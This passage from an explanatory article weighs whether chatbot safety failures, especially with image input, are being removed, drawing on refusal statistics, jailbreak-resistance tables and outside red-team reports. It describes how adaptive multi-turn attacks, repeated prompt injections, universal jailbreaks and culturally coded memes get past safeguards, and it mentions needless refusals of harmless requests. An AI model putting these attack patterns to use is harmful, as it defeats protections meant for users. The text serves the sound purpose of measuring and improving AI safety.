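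SecureBio, an outside organization, tested whether Astra and its safeguards refused dangerous biology requests. They refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. About one in six dangerous requests still got through, although SecureBio had noted of the earlier model that such answers vary widely in risk.

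The best independent evidence on image input comes from *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which examined seven models, including two that generate pictures. Its testers combined standard benchmarks, deliberate attacks, tests in several languages and checks of compliance with rules. They used the same procedure for all seven models, so the scores are easier to compare than those in different companies' system cards.

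*A Safety Report*, XSafeAI's summary of the same work, ranks GPT-5.2 first on the benchmarks that combine text and pictures, with 92.14 percent safe answers. Grok 4.1 Fast and Doubao 1.8 were far behind. The models did well when a harmless text and a harmless picture became dangerous together, the risk that worried OpenAI in 2023. They did much worse on memes whose harmful meaning depends on cultural knowledge, with scores as low as 44 percent.

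GPT-5.2's average implies an unsafe answer to about one request in 13, compared with no more than one in 50 for GPT-5 in any category of OpenAI's test. The two tests used different requests, graders and models, so the gap doesn't mean OpenAI's figures are wrong. It does show how much a safety score depends on who chose the requests. A meme has little in common with a plain request for illicit advice, and a developer that didn't include memes in its tests would have no reason to notice the problem.

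The same testers found that models often resisted attacks built from fixed templates but were highly vulnerable to attackers that adapted over several turns. This fits OpenAI's experience with Astra and Gray Swan's finding that repeated prompt injection attempts succeed more often than single ones.

The testers chose hard requests, while most people who upload a photo want something like a recipe, so none of these figures measures how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

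### Are the flaws being removed?

Optimists can treat these failures as ordinary software defects. Testers find one, developers train against it, and the next version no longer has it. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra and found that none had become materially more effective. Its tests of typed jailbreaks show how quickly such fixes can arrive. GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and Astra followed eight weeks later. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

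| Type of harmful request | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 |

The comparison is biased in Astra's favor. OpenAI's automated attackers had designed these prompts to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly and make a model with different weaknesses look better. The commentary on Astra's system card raises the same objection, noting that Astra got to "move last".

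But the objection doesn't explain the whole improvement. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training examples. Suppose Astra resisted every prompt from the familiar attackers. To reach 97.3 percent overall on high-risk biology, its rate *r* on the unfamiliar half must have been at least

$$r_{\text{Astra}} \geq 2 \times 97.3 - 100 = 94.6 \text{ percent}$$

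GPT-5.6 Sol resisted at most 11.6 percent (2 × 5.8) of the same half. Astra's training therefore carried over to attacks from a source it hadn't trained on, at least in biology. The same conclusion doesn't follow for cybersecurity, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher and may already have resisted most of the unfamiliar half.

There is similar evidence for pictures. The repair that Zhang and colleagues developed for open models also worked on requests that were not used in training. On OpenAI's image test, according to Wizwand, GPT-4o gave safe answers to 94.6 percent of requests for illicit help and 95.6 percent of those on attack planning, while the main GPT-5 model reached 98.6 and 100 percent.

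The pessimistic case begins with the number of situations that testers have to cover. If a chatbot accepts *k* kinds of input, a request can contain any of

$$2^k - 1$$

combinations of them. Text alone gives one. Adding pictures makes three, adding speech makes seven, and adding video makes fifteen, before anyone considers what the inputs contain or what tools the chatbot can use. OpenAI also changes its models often. It updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both May and June 2026, replaced it in August and released three GPT-6 models in September. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists cards for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An automated test can keep up with this pace more easily than human red teamers can.

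Training against one problem can also make another worse, or at least fail to prevent it. On OpenAI's typed test for gore, successive ChatGPT models scored 81.2, 60.4, 79.7, 82.7 and 76.5 percent. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card*, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5 on personal data (100 percent, up from 96.6) but lower on harassment (74.7 percent, down from 81.5). On the image test, results for self-harm improved between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, while those for extremism got worse. The scores don't rise steadily, although not every dip is a real decline, given the size of these tests.

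New kinds of failure matter more to this argument than drops in scores on older tests. An image safety test made up of disallowed requests with pictures wouldn't have included the viral request to restore a missing photo, because that request asked for nothing harmful and came without a picture. OpenAI thinks any model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests.

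The disagreement is largely about how far a repair carries over. If training on some harmful requests also protects a model in untested situations, the growing number of combinations matters much less. Refusals carried over from text to speech in GPT-4o, and Astra's carried over to an unfamiliar attacker. They carried over poorly from text to pictures in the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including two commercial models from the past year. Memes were still a problem for the leading models in January 2026.

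On this evidence, developers are removing the failures they know about, and newer training methods also prevent some unknown ones. There is less evidence that image input as a whole is getting steadily safer. OpenAI's largest measured gains are on jailbreaks and prompt injections in general, while its image scores were already close to the maximum in 2025 and have since both risen and fallen. Failures can also increase while the failure rate falls. If the rate halves but people upload three times as many photos, there will be 50% more harmful answers.

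Better measurements could narrow the dispute. An outside organization could run the same large, secret set of picture requests on every new model for several years, including harmless photos to catch needless refusals. It could also record how many hours skilled testers need to find the first serious failure in each release. If that time kept growing even as companies added new kinds of input, the optimists would have a much stronger case.
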